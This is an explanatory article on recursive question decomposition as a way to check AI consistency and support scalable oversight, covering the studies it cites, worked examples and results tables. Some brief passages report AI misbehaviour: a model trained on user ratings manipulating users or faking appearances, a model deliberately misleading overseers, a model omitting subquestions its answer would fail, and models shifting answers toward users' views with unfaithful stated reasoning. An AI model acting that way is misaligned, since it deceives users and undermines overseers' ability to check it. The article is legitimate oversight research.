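# Recursive question decomposition for testing an AI's consistency and overseeing its answers

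## Why an overseer would ask follow-up questions

Recursive question decomposition is a method for examining an AI system's answer to a hard question. Someone breaks the question into easier subquestions whose answers together settle it, then keeps splitting any that are still too hard until each one can be answered or checked on its own. Researchers use the method to test whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, and to help a person or a weaker model judge something too hard to judge directly.

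An overseer needs follow-up questions because the usual way of testing an AI depends on having known correct answers (the ground truth). A tester puts questions to the model and counts how many of its answers match the answer key. This doesn't work without a key, and a key written by people is only useful while those people are more reliable than the model.

Physicists ran into a mild form of this problem in 2026. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each typically a day's work or less for a world expert, together with the experts' own solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of them right. The graders had initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When they went back to the experts, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they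 corrected them, the model's answer turned out to be right in every case.

The graders could recover because the people who had set the problems were available to redo the calculation. Someone without that expertise would have had two conflicting answers and no way to choose between them. In ordinary use, the user usually has one fluent reply and no second answer to compare it with.

The same problem can arise when each line is easy to read but there are too many lines. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, into a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 having AI read the transcripts, then wondered how to know that the AI had reported them correctly.

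*Scalable oversight* covers methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge correctly unaided. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ask that the supervision stay reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance, including when a model knows things its overseers don't or is deliberately misleading them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the overseer has substantially fewer resources than the system, and that the method has to work even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning it is assessing. The *judge* is the person or weaker model that gives the final verdict.

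A judge who can't check an answer could grade something easier instead. For example, the judge could grade a summary by how often its words relate to the topic, or advice by how satisfied the user reports being. This becomes a problem when developers train a model hard on the substitute measure. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) warns that a system trained to maximize reported satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

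Follow-up questions let the judge keep working on the original question. Bowman and colleagues imagine people with no medical training trying to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting clinicians or medical literature. They suggest that these people could start by asking the question in many different ways and accepting only answers that are consistent and backed by consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. They note that this is not guaranteed to work.

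### The First Lady example

Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, a study of whether models' answers to the parts of a question match their answers to the whole, use the question "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" Most people would answer it by way of the President, and that gives a natural split:

- Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?
  - Who was President when World War 2 ended?
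    - When did World War 2 end?
    - Who was President on that date?
  - Who was his wife?

This is a *tree of questions*. The original question is the root, and each question's subquestions are its branches. A question that nobody splits further is a *leaf question*. The three leaf questions here are the date, the President on that date, and the President's wife. They have to be answered in order because the second and third each depend on the previous answer.

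Suppose the overseer asks a model the whole root question and gets the *direct answer*, "Eleanor Roosevelt". The overseer then asks the leaf questions one at a time, inserting each answer into the next question, and gets 2 September 1945, Harry Truman and Bess Truman. "Bess Truman" is the *composed answer*, built from the answers to the subquestions.

Only one woman was First Lady on the day the war ended, so at least one of the two answers is wrong. The overseer can conclude this without knowing any American history, just by seeing that the two names belong to different people and that both routes should lead to the same person.

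The overseer cannot tell from the conflict which answer is wrong. Here the direct answer is wrong, because Franklin Roosevelt, who was President for most of the war, died in April 1945, before Germany or Japan surrendered. But if the war had ended in March 1945 and the model had got the date wrong, the overseer would have seen the same two names, and "Eleanor Roosevelt" would have been correct. Both answers could also be wrong. Each of the three steps supporting the composed answer depends on the one before, so an error in the date would carry through to the end, and the overseer should not favor that answer just because it comes with those steps.

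Answers can also conflict because the split changed the question. If the model gives the date as just "1945", the next question becomes "Who was President in 1945?", which has two correct answers, Roosevelt until 12 April and Truman afterwards. A model could then answer every leaf question correctly and still end up with the wrong First Lady. So an overseer can infer a mistake from differing answers only if the split preserves the meaning of the original question.

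*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the same reasoning without splitting a question into parts. If a forecasting model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, an overseer can tell before the tournament that at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but not which one. A *consistency check* is a test of whether several answers can all be true, and it doesn't require knowing which of them are.

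Passing the check proves much less than failing it, because the same mistake can affect both answers. A model that wrongly dated Roosevelt's death to the end of 1945 would probably answer "Eleanor Roosevelt" by both routes.

Besides the warning, the overseer now has smaller questions to look up. With an almanac, each of the three leaf questions takes a minute to answer. The root question would take almost as little time, which is why this is only a toy example. In the cases that matter for oversight, the judge can't check the answer to the root question directly but can hopefully check the answers to the leaf questions.

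### Three uses of the tree

The overseer in the example used the tree to test the model. An overseer can also use the same tree to reach a better answer or to produce a training signal, meaning the labels or scores that indicate during training which outputs are better. These three uses are easy to confuse, but they have different requirements.

An overseer can test a model's consistency by comparing its answers with each other. The overseer only has to recognize when two answers conflict, and doesn't need a trusted answer to any of the questions.

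Replacing a model's direct answer with one composed from its answers to subquestions does not reliably improve accuracy. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang et al., 2026) tested nine models on 1,433 questions that each require several facts, asking each question once whole and once through subquestions, all checked by hand. Splitting helped the smaller models a good deal. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-72B, a mid-sized open model, went from 31.7% correct to 58.5% when the prompt laid out the subquestions. On the same set, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three strongest models in the study, fell from 83.7% to 75.6%. Across all six sets, those three mostly gained little or lost a few points. The models date from 2025, but stronger ones seem unlikely to have regained these accuracy gains on questions of this kind. Yet a conflict between the direct and composed answers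 was still a precise sign of error in the large models in the study, so splitting can remain useful for testing answers even when it no longer improves them.

Madhwal and colleagues could tell which models improved because their questions came with an answer key. An overseer without one has reason to prefer the composed answer only if someone can vouch for the answers it is built from. Using decomposition for oversight therefore requires a judge for the leaf questions and some assurance that their answers together answer the original question.

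An overseer also needs reliable judgments when producing a training signal, and the stakes are higher because a mistaken judgment can affect more than one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much of the work on scalable oversight has this purpose, whereas an overseer of a model already in use is often a person deciding whether to accept a single answer. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarize whole novels. They cut the books into passages, had the model summarize the passages, then had it summarize those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could judge each step against the short text that went into it. Collecting judgments from people who had read each book would have cost over 50 times as much per example. The resulting summaries were sensible but often left out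 important details, and about 5% of them matched the quality of human-written ones.

The judge of the small questions does not have to be a person, or even be present when they are answered. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had small models generate their own training labels for large problems by joining their answers to small ones. In one task, the model first learned to cross a single room, then had to find a route through a grid of connected rooms. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended up averaging 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began at 79.9% reached only 19.4%. No human checked the small answers, but the result depended heavily on their accuracy.

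Some methods go beyond checking consistency and train on it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a procedure in which a model labels a set of questions, a program repairs the labels that contradict each other, and the model trains on the result and labels again, all without a human judge. According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), methods of this family have matched training on correct labels. The same paper traces the supervision to pretraining, the earlier stage in which the model learned from a vast body of text, so the reliability of these methods depends on what the model learned then. Training for consistency probably also makes consistency checks less useful, because the model will contradict itself less often, including on questions where it is wrong.

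### Origins and working parts

Splitting a task into parts is an old idea in machine learning, and Wu and colleagues cite examples from 1992 and 1993. Its use for overseeing AI dates from three closely connected projects in 2018. In May, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In October, Christiano and colleagues published iterated amplification, which trains a model on answers that a person assembles from the model's own answers to subquestions. The third project, *Factored Cognition*, was run by the nonprofit Ought and studied whether people could solve hard problems by combining many small contributions from workers who don't know the big picture. It started from a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself,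 each of whom also has 15 minutes and might have 100 assistants in turn. In talks in spring 2018, Ought described a working version in which a different person handled each subquestion, producing "a tree of questions and answers". Paul Christiano co-wrote both papers and sat on Ought's board, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treated the three proposals as closely related.

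To use the method, someone first has to write the subquestions and get them answered separately, so that the model cannot bend one answer to fit another. It is still uncertain how many real questions allow this. The 2018 amplification experiments used a hand-written program to split up artificial problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. Next, the overseer compares the direct and composed answers, which is harder when they are paragraphs instead of names, and works out what a match or a conflict implies about the truth. If the overseer wants a judgment on the root question as well as a warning of inconsistency, someone has to combine the small answers. A large tree has far more branches than any judge can read, so someone must also choose which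 branch to examine. In debate, an opponent with a reason to find the weak branch makes that choice. Finally, a person or a weaker model has to judge the leaf questions, and how often they judge correctly largely determines how the method compares with other proposals for scalable oversight.

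## Writing the subquestions and answering them separately

The first two steps of the method are splitting a question and answering its parts. Together they fit in a few lines of pseudocode, because each part goes through the same procedure as the whole:

```
answer(question, depth):
    if depth = 0, or the question is easy enough:
        return ask_model(question)
    notes = empty list
    for each subquestion in split(question):
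        fill any blanks in subquestion from notes
        result = answer(subquestion, depth - 1)
        add (subquestion, result) to notes
    return ask_model(question, notes)
```

Here `depth` is the number of further layers of splitting the overseer allows. A depth of 2 is enough to produce the whole First Lady tree. The function calls itself on the question about the President with a depth of 1, splits that question again, and returns "Harry Truman", which fills the blank in the question about his wife.

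The skeleton comes from Ought's *Recursive amplification*, part of a programming tutorial. Ought's code is simpler. It doesn't test whether a question is easy, so it keeps splitting questions until it reaches the depth limit. It also answers all of a question's subquestions at the same time, so the answer to one can't fill a blank in another. Ought leaves both improvements as exercises.

The last line of the pseudocode has a hidden weakness. Ought's prompt includes the earlier answers as background, with an instruction to use them "where helpful". A model can follow that instruction without using any of them and give the answer it would have given anyway.

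### Ways to split a question

In a chain, one answer fills a placeholder in the next question. Madhwal and colleagues use the example "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" They ask first for the founding members, then for those countries' capitals, then for the northernmost of those capitals. Each answer has a declared type, such as a list, so that it is in a form the next question can use.

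Other questions split into parallel parts. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of whether the bands The Shins and Paramore formed in that order. The model needs two dates, 1996 and 2004, and can look for them in either order or at the same time. A wrong date for The Shins could make the final answer wrong, but it wouldn't change the question about Paramore, whereas in a chain, a wrong list of countries changes every question after it.

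An overseer can also start from an answer and ask what it implies. If Bess Truman was First Lady when the war ended, her husband must have been President that day and must have taken office earlier. Questions about these implications can expose a wrong answer, though they can't produce the right one. The World Cup forecasts in the previous section work this way.

Models that choose their own subquestions also write a fourth sort. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that their model often began with a general question about the topic, to collect background. Background can help a model answer, but every background answer could be correct and the final answer still wrong, so a tree built from such questions is not much use for testing consistency. For that purpose the overseer needs the stricter standard that Madhwal and colleagues set, under which a model that answers every subquestion correctly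 must also answer the original question correctly.

A split can easily miss that standard, as the European Union question shows. "Founding members" usually means the six countries that started the project in the 1950s. Berlin is the furthest north of their capitals, just ahead of Amsterdam, so the answer is Germany. If the split leaves out the word "founding", the answer becomes Finland. It becomes Denmark if the first subquestion asks which countries belonged to the Union when it came into being in 1993, because Denmark was one of the twelve members then. Both splits change the question, as the bare "1945" did in the First Lady example.

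A split can also make no progress. "Which of the founders has the capital closest to the North Pole?" only restates the original question, and a recursive procedure can keep producing such restatements until it reaches its depth limit. More often, I would guess, one part contains nearly all the difficulty. Splitting "Is this drug safe for this patient?" into "What is the patient's age?" and "Is the drug safe for a patient of that age and condition?" produces one trivial question and one as hard as the original.

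Checking by hand catches most of this, though perhaps not all. In the European Union split printed by Madhwal and colleagues, the last subquestion asks for the northernmost city, while the original question asks for a country. Someone comparing "Berlin" with "Germany" would have to notice that the step from city to country is missing.

### Who writes the split

A person, the tested model or a second model can write the subquestions. Madhwal and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to split questions that had no step-by-step annotations into subquestions, and people then checked every split in the study. This approach suits research, where the point is to rule out bad splits as a cause of disagreement, but it works less well for oversight because a person who can't answer a question may not know what the answer depends on.

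Having the tested model write the subquestions is the cheapest option, but it creates the most obvious conflict of interest. The model can leave out the subquestion that its answer would fail, with or without anything like intent. Using a second model avoids that problem, but it may overlook the same things if it learned from similar data.

Splitting a problem well is a separate skill from answering it well. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave GPT-5.2 long reasoning problems made of interdependent subproblems. The model solved 38.7% of them unaided, 50.6% when it could write code that called a model on the parts, and 65.6% when the prompt also included hints on how to split the problems. On the mathematics and computer science problems, a bad split was much worse than none. When the model had to work out the split itself, its mathematics score fell from 26.0%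 to 5.6%, then rose to 32.0% with the hints. Its computer science score fell from 40.4% to 11.0%, then rose to 46.0%.

### Socratic Questioning and the decision to stop

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Socratic Questioning*, published a fully recursive version in which one model, ChatGPT, does all the work. For each question, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. The model answers the question and rates its confidence as high, medium or low.
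2. If the confidence is high, the algorithm returns the answer.
3. Otherwise the model writes a few subquestions, and each goes through the same procedure from step 1.
4. The model rewrites each subquestion and its answer as a single statement, which the algorithm calls a hint.
5. The model tries the original question again with the hints in front of it.

Each attempt at the same question is a turn. The algorithm has fixed limits on depth and on the number of turns, because without them the recursion might never end. When it reaches either limit, it accepts the model's answer, even if the model's confidence is low.

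The method averaged 50.7% accuracy with up to three turns across four sets of questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and logic, compared with 45.1% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 gained about five points on each of the two sets Xu and colleagues tested it on.

More turns on the original question tended to help on the mathematics set, but more depth tended to hurt, and one physics question shows why. A spinning system contracts with no external torque, so it rotates faster, and the model has to say what happens to its angular momentum. The correct answer is that it stays the same. At a shallow depth, the model asked itself what affects the speed of a spinning system and got "Conservation of angular momentum", which was the hint it needed. With more depth allowed, it went on to ask how rotational speed relates to angular momentum, without mentioning the contraction, and got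 the answer that the two are directly proportional. That is true of an object that keeps its shape, but not of one that is contracting. The new hint replaced the good one, and the model concluded that angular momentum increases.

The stopping rule is also unreliable because it depends on the model's rating of its own confidence. Xu and colleagues report that ChatGPT was overconfident and so rarely asked subquestions. The model could also be underconfident. On a question about the speed of sound, it had the right answer on its second turn but rated its confidence as only medium, so it collected more hints and then abandoned the correct answer.

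Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems*, argue that the usual alternatives for deciding when to stop also fail. A fixed number of steps is too many for easy questions and too few for hard ones. A token budget tracks how many tokens the reasoning uses, not how much further reasoning would help. Self-reported confidence is least accurate on the hardest questions, where the decision to stop matters.

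Their proposal compares two orders of work. Suppose a system keeps a record $\theta$ of its claims, conflicts and open questions. Let $P_e$ be the operation of adding a new piece of evidence $e$, and $Q$ the operation of tidying the record by settling conflicts and merging duplicates. The order-gap is

$$\Omega(\theta; e) = \lVert Q(P_e(\theta)) - P_e(Q(\theta)) \rVert,$$

the distance between the record the system gets by adding and then tidying and the one it gets by tidying and then adding. If the two are nearly the same for several steps in a row, more evidence probably won't change much, and the system stops. Guha and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional worked example, so how well it would work with a language model is an open question. They are also clear that a small gap doesn't mean the answer is true. A system can settle on a mistake.

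These rules all concern whether the model has finished, but an overseer needs the decomposition to stop at questions the judge can check. A model can be highly confident, and even correct, about a leaf question that no available judge could verify.

### What depth costs

If every question splits into $b$ subquestions and the tree has $d$ layers below the root, the number of questions is

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1} - 1}{b - 1}.$$

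Splitting each question into three subquestions gives 13 questions in total at depth 2 and 121 at depth 4. Splitting each into five gives 781 at depth 4. The number of model calls is somewhat higher, because each question that gets split needs one call to write the subquestions and another to combine their answers. The 121 questions take 161 calls and the 781 take 937, not counting any calls spent deciding whether to stop.

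Stopping early keeps the trees far smaller in practice. Socratic Questioning averaged 9.2 calls and 34 seconds per question with up to two turns, and 18.7 calls and 54 seconds with up to three. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning took one call and about 3 seconds.

Evidence on deeper trees comes mostly from Recursive Language Models, a system Zhang and colleagues built for texts too long for a model to read at once. The system stores the text as a variable in a Python session. The model receives only a few facts about the text, such as its length and opening, and writes code that cuts the text into pieces and calls a model on them. At depth 1, those calls go to an ordinary model. At depth 2, each called model has its own Python session and can make further calls.

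Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, reproduced the experiments with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, and added depth 2. The easier test involves finding a number hidden in a long irrelevant text. When DeepSeek read the text directly, it got every question right, in an average of 3.6 seconds. Its accuracy fell to 85% at depth 1, with an average time of 89.3 seconds, and to 70% at depth 2, with an average of 344.5 seconds. Kimi K2's accuracy fell from 100% to 90% at both depths, and its average time at depth 2 was 545.5 seconds.

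Wang's logs show some of the failures. One question asked for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text. At depth 2, DeepSeek replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which had nothing to do with the text. On a question from a harder test, DeepSeek spent over 12 minutes writing out its steps and making new calls to verify answers it had already extracted. Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of Python instead of an answer.

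The harder test, called OOLONG, requires a model to classify almost every line of a long text and then count or compare the labels. The revised version of Zhang and colleagues' paper also covers greater depths, so the two sets of results can go side by side:

| OOLONG score (%) | Model alone | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Zhang and colleagues) | 44.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
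| Qwen3-Coder (Zhang and colleagues) | 36.0 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 (Wang) | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 | not tested |
| Kimi K2 (Wang) | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 | not tested |

The rows are not comparable with each other, since Wang used shorter texts and only 20 questions per condition, each run once. DeepSeek's drop from 42.1 to 33.7 amounts to less than two questions. Its jump from 0 to 42.1 probably reflects formatting more than reasoning. According to Wang's notes on an early run that also scored zero, the model had found the answers but wrapped them in long explanations that the grader rejected. The fall from 100% to 70% on the hidden-number test is harder to dismiss because it amounts to six questions out of 20.

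Deeper recursion seems to help when the task needs it and the individual calls are reliable, so Wang's conclusion that it breaks current models seems too broad. On a variant of OOLONG that requires comparing pairs of entries, GPT-5 scored almost zero alone, 58.0 at depth 1, 65.5 at depth 2 and 76.0 at depth 3. Qwen3-Coder did not improve with depth on that test. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to syntax errors, which Qwen3-Coder made much more often and which could occur at every added layer. All four models date from 2025. Current ones probably make such errors much less often, so the depth at which recursion starts to do harm has probably changed.

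There is also a theoretical reason to allow deep recursion. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that if recursion depth stays fixed however long the problem is, a model can solve only what it could also solve by managing a single context well, for example by summarizing as it goes. If depth can grow with the problem, a model whose context grows only polynomially with the problem can solve problems that need exponential time, while the same model without recursion is limited to those solvable in polynomial time. These results concern what some model could compute in principle if every call were done correctly, so they don't establish how deep an overseer should go with a model that makes mistakes.

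### Why the answers have to be separate

Suppose the overseer asks the First Lady question first, gets "Eleanor Roosevelt", and then asks in the same conversation who was President when the war ended. The model might say "Franklin Roosevelt", which is wrong but consistent with its first answer. The check will then miss an error that a new conversation might have revealed.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured how much a model's earlier answer affects its next one. Armstrong tested 22 open models on 3,600 pairs of yes-or-no questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong wrote the first answer into the conversation as the model's own, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and compared the odds of "Yes" to the second question. The two conversations differed only in that one token, so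 any difference in the second answer had to come from it.

The earlier answer shifted the later one, although the prompt didn't include an instruction to be consistent. Armstrong also traced most of the effect to a single direction in each model's internal activity. Within each model, the direction was the same for every topic, and removing it left at most 17% of the effect.

Some of this influence is reasonable, since whether chess is a sport bears on whether it is mainly a hobby. The first answer also sometimes pushed the second in the opposite direction, so a shared conversation can create false conflicts as well as false agreement. The questions were mostly matters of opinion or classification. The effect may well be weaker for factual questions that a model answers reliably, but overseers don't worry about those.

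The remedy is to answer each subquestion in a new context, where the model sees only that question and whatever the overseer chooses to include. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a model built around this idea. The model opens a local context to solve each subproblem and returns only the answer, so the parent context doesn't include the intermediate work.

Answering subquestions separately can make the results worse. Madhwal and colleagues compared answering all the subquestions in one call with answering each in its own call, where the model could see neither the original question nor the other steps. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with separate calls on all six sets of questions. Compared with answering directly, GPT-5.1 scored 0.4 points higher on one set with a single call and 7.8 points lower with separate calls. The subquestions were the same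 in both cases, so the loss came from how the models answered them. The most likely reason is that a subquestion cut off from the original question can lose a detail it needs, as in the spinning-system mistake.

### Separation and faithfulness

The experiments by Radhakrishnan and colleagues asked whether separation also makes a model's stated reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to the reasoning that actually produced its answer. They compared three ways of prompting a model from the Claude 1.3 generation:

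- **Chain of thought.** The model reasons step by step in one context, then answers.
- **Decomposition in one context.** The model writes a subquestion, answers it, writes the next, and so on, then answers the original question.
- **Decomposition across separate contexts.** The model lists subquestions, and fresh contexts answer those that don't depend on others. The model then fills in the blanks, revises the list and repeats until it signals that it has enough. Finally it answers the original question from the collected answers.

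The tests used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four datasets. HotpotQA requires combining several facts, and StrategyQA requires working out which steps are needed. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, and TruthfulQA collects questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

Nobody can observe a model's real reasoning directly, so the researchers tested for properties that faithful reasoning should have. First they cut the reasoning short at each step and had the model answer from what was left. If the model reached the same final answer from a small part of its reasoning, it probably didn't need the rest. Then they planted a mistake in one step, had the model regenerate the steps after it, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer rarely changed, the model probably wasn't relying on the reasoning.

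The other two tests each added a misleading cue to the prompt. In one, every worked example had "A" as its correct answer. In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer before asking for the model's view. The model never mentioned these cues in its reasoning, so any drop in accuracy meant that something other than the stated reasoning had influenced the answer.

| | Chain of thought | One context | Separate contexts |
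|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher is more faithful) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy change when examples are always "A" (points) | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| Accuracy change when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

Separate contexts were the most faithful on every row, although the researchers attributed the 2.1-point gain to noise and saw no real difference between the methods on that test. They improved accuracy less than chain of thought did. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model answered 79.7% of questions correctly. Chain of thought raised that by 6.3 points, while decomposition across separate contexts raised it by only 2.1, about a third as much.

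Decomposition in one context did much better than chain of thought when the researchers planted mistakes, but worse when the user suggested an answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues rank it as more faithful overall, but that ranking depends on rescaling the test results and weighting them equally. For an overseer worried about a model changing its answers to fit a cue, it looks like the worst of the three methods. Subquestions alone don't prevent this if the model can still see the cue while answering them.

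Even in the best results, a lot of the reasoning was unfaithful. The researchers judged that over two thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer, yet with separate contexts only about a third of answers changed. So the model often kept its old answer despite the reasoning it was given, much as Ought's wording "where helpful" would permit.

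Answering subquestions in separate contexts can look more effective than it is. In another experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues had users describe their own views before asking about politics, philosophy or language research, and counted how often the model's answers disagreed with those views. If the user's views had no effect, the answers would disagree with them about half the time. They did so in 14.7% of cases with separate contexts and 4.7% with chain of thought. The researchers declined to count this as a gain in faithfulness because the model still tried to infer what the user believed, but left the necessary information out of its subquestions, so the separate contexts couldn't use it. Leaving out information also hurt the model on ordinary questions, where it sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense alone, got no useful answer, and repeated the subquestion.

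### Newer models

These results all came from one model in 2023, before models trained to reason at length were common. Reasoning has since become more faithful in some respects. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, though that study tested only hints about what the user wanted to hear. If chain of thought has become more faithful, decomposition has less room to improve on it.

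The most direct recent test supports the same conclusion. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, rebuilt the separate-context method and ran it on two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma-4-12B. They used 100 questions designed to bring out social bias, such as which of two women at a conference knew her material, the one who used a wheelchair or the one with blonde hair. For each detail in a question, they measured how much the answer changed when they altered that detail and how often the model's explanation gave it as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, so a perfect score is 1.

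Decomposition raised the score from 0.780 to 0.825 on the smaller Qwen model, from 0.733 to 0.781 on the larger one, and from 0.622 to 0.717 on Gemma. These gains are in the expected direction, but the uncertainty intervals overlap heavily. A second measure was how well the explanation helps another model predict the answer to a slightly different question. It improved a little on both Qwen models and got worse on Gemma.

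More important for oversight, decomposition did not reduce hidden influences, which are details that considerably affected the answer but seldom appeared in the explanation. The larger Qwen model had 12 of these without any intervention, and no fewer when its questions were split. Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the model choosing the subquestions has read the whole question, so the wheelchair can influence what it asks even though the fresh contexts may never see that detail.

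Their own method removes every detail from the question that the model didn't cite as a reason in its first explanation, then asks again in a new context. This cut the hidden influences in the larger Qwen model from 12 to 6. Removing these details before decomposing the question gave the highest faithfulness scores on both Qwen models, 0.890 and 0.843. The method depends on another model to identify the details correctly, and it worked poorly on the smaller Qwen model, which cited different details each time it answered. An overseer could use a simpler version, removing the user's opinions and other irrelevant cues from the question before anyone splits it.

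## Comparing the answers

Once the model has answered the question whole and in parts, the overseer has to decide whether the answers are consistent. The simplest check compares the direct answer with the answer composed from the parts. The overseer can also have a second model question the first about its answer, or ask several questions whose answers must obey a known rule, as with the World Cup forecasts. These checks don't require an answer key, but each requires something in its place, such as a decomposition that preserves the question's meaning or a rule that holds.

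### The compositionality gap

A model can answer every part of a question correctly and still get the full question wrong. For example, it might correctly name a book's author and give that author's year of birth, yet give the wrong year when asked directly what year the book's author was born. Press and colleagues documented this failure in the GPT-3 family in 2022, using two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and called it the *compositionality gap*.

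*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap for a pair of functions, such as $f$, which maps a book to its author, and $g$, which maps an author to their year of birth. The gap is the proportion of examples in which the model gets both $x \to f(x)$ and $f(x) \to g(f(x))$ right but gets $x \to g(f(x))$ wrong. The paper confirms the gap in newer models and on a wider range of tasks, including adding 100 to a number and doubling the result.

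Measuring the gap requires an answer key to confirm that the model got both steps right and the whole question wrong. But when a model fails this way, it reaches the correct answer through the steps and gives a wrong one when asked directly, and an overseer doesn't need a key to notice that the two answers differ.

### Operadic consistency

Bottman and colleagues turned this into a test called *operadic consistency*. A model is operadically consistent on a tree of questions if its direct answer to the root question agrees with its composed answer. The name comes from operads, mathematical structures for operations that take several inputs, give one output and can be plugged into each other. Bottman and Richardson set out the general theory in a companion paper, *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs* (2026).

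The formal version starts from question templates. Let $\mathcal{Q}(k)$ be the set of templates with $k$ blanks. "When did World War 2 end?" has no blanks, and "Who was President at –?" has one. The composition

$$\circ_i : \mathcal{Q}(k) \times \mathcal{Q}(\ell) \to \mathcal{Q}(k + \ell - 1)$$

inserts a template with $\ell$ blanks into the $i$-th blank of a template with $k$ blanks. One blank disappears because the inserted template fills it. Inserting the question about the war into the question about the President gives "Who was President when World War 2 ended?", which has $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$ blanks and is therefore a complete question.

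Now let $m(q; v)$ be the answer that model $m$ gives after someone fills the blank in $q$ with the value $v$. For a chain of two questions, where $q_1$ has no blanks and $q_2$ has one, the model is consistent if

$$m(q_2 \circ_1 q_1) = m(q_2;\, m(q_1)).$$

The left side is the direct answer and the right side is the composed answer. On a larger tree, the composed answer is worked out in the same way, from the leaf questions upward.

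In a typed operad, each blank accepts only one type of value and each question returns only one type. Types could catch some of the bad splits in the previous section. The answer to the European Union question must be a country, so a final subquestion that returns a city would not fit. Madhwal and colleagues declared both cities and countries as text, so their types were too coarse to catch this error.

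Bottman and colleagues tested twelve models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 403 to 625 questions from each of four datasets. Two of the datasets, HotpotQA and StrategyQA, appeared in the previous section. MuSiQue questions also require combining facts, and DROP questions are about a passage and mostly have numerical answers. Human annotators had split every question into two subquestions, so each question took three calls to the model: one for the whole question, one for the first subquestion, and one for the second with the first answer inserted.

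They compared the results with two common ways of estimating whether a model is right. In repeated sampling, the model reasons through the same question ten times with some randomness, and the score is how well the ten answers agree. In self-evaluation, the model sees its own answer and gives a probability that it is correct. The table gives the correlation between each score and accuracy across the models:

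| Correlation with accuracy | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct against composed answer | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Repeated sampling, ten answers | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Self-evaluation (nine models) | 0.02 | −0.42 | −0.04 | 0.21 |

Repeated sampling probably does badly on two datasets because a model with a firm misconception gives the same wrong answer ten times. Splitting the question makes the model work out the answer in a different way.

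These correlations are across models, and each number in the first two rows is based on twelve of them. More consistent models also tend to be more accurate. Bottman and colleagues used this to predict each model's accuracy from its consistency and the results of the other eleven. The predictions were off by 3.0 percentage points on average and by 13.1 at worst. The method requires an answer key for the other eleven models, though not for the model being predicted, so an overseer couldn't use it on a kind of question that nobody has ever been able to grade.

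The results are more mixed on how well the check works question by question, which an overseer needs to know when deciding whether to trust a single answer. Used alone, the check was better than any other signal at predicting which answers were correct on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. It was slightly worse than the best sampling measure on StrategyQA and much worse on DROP.

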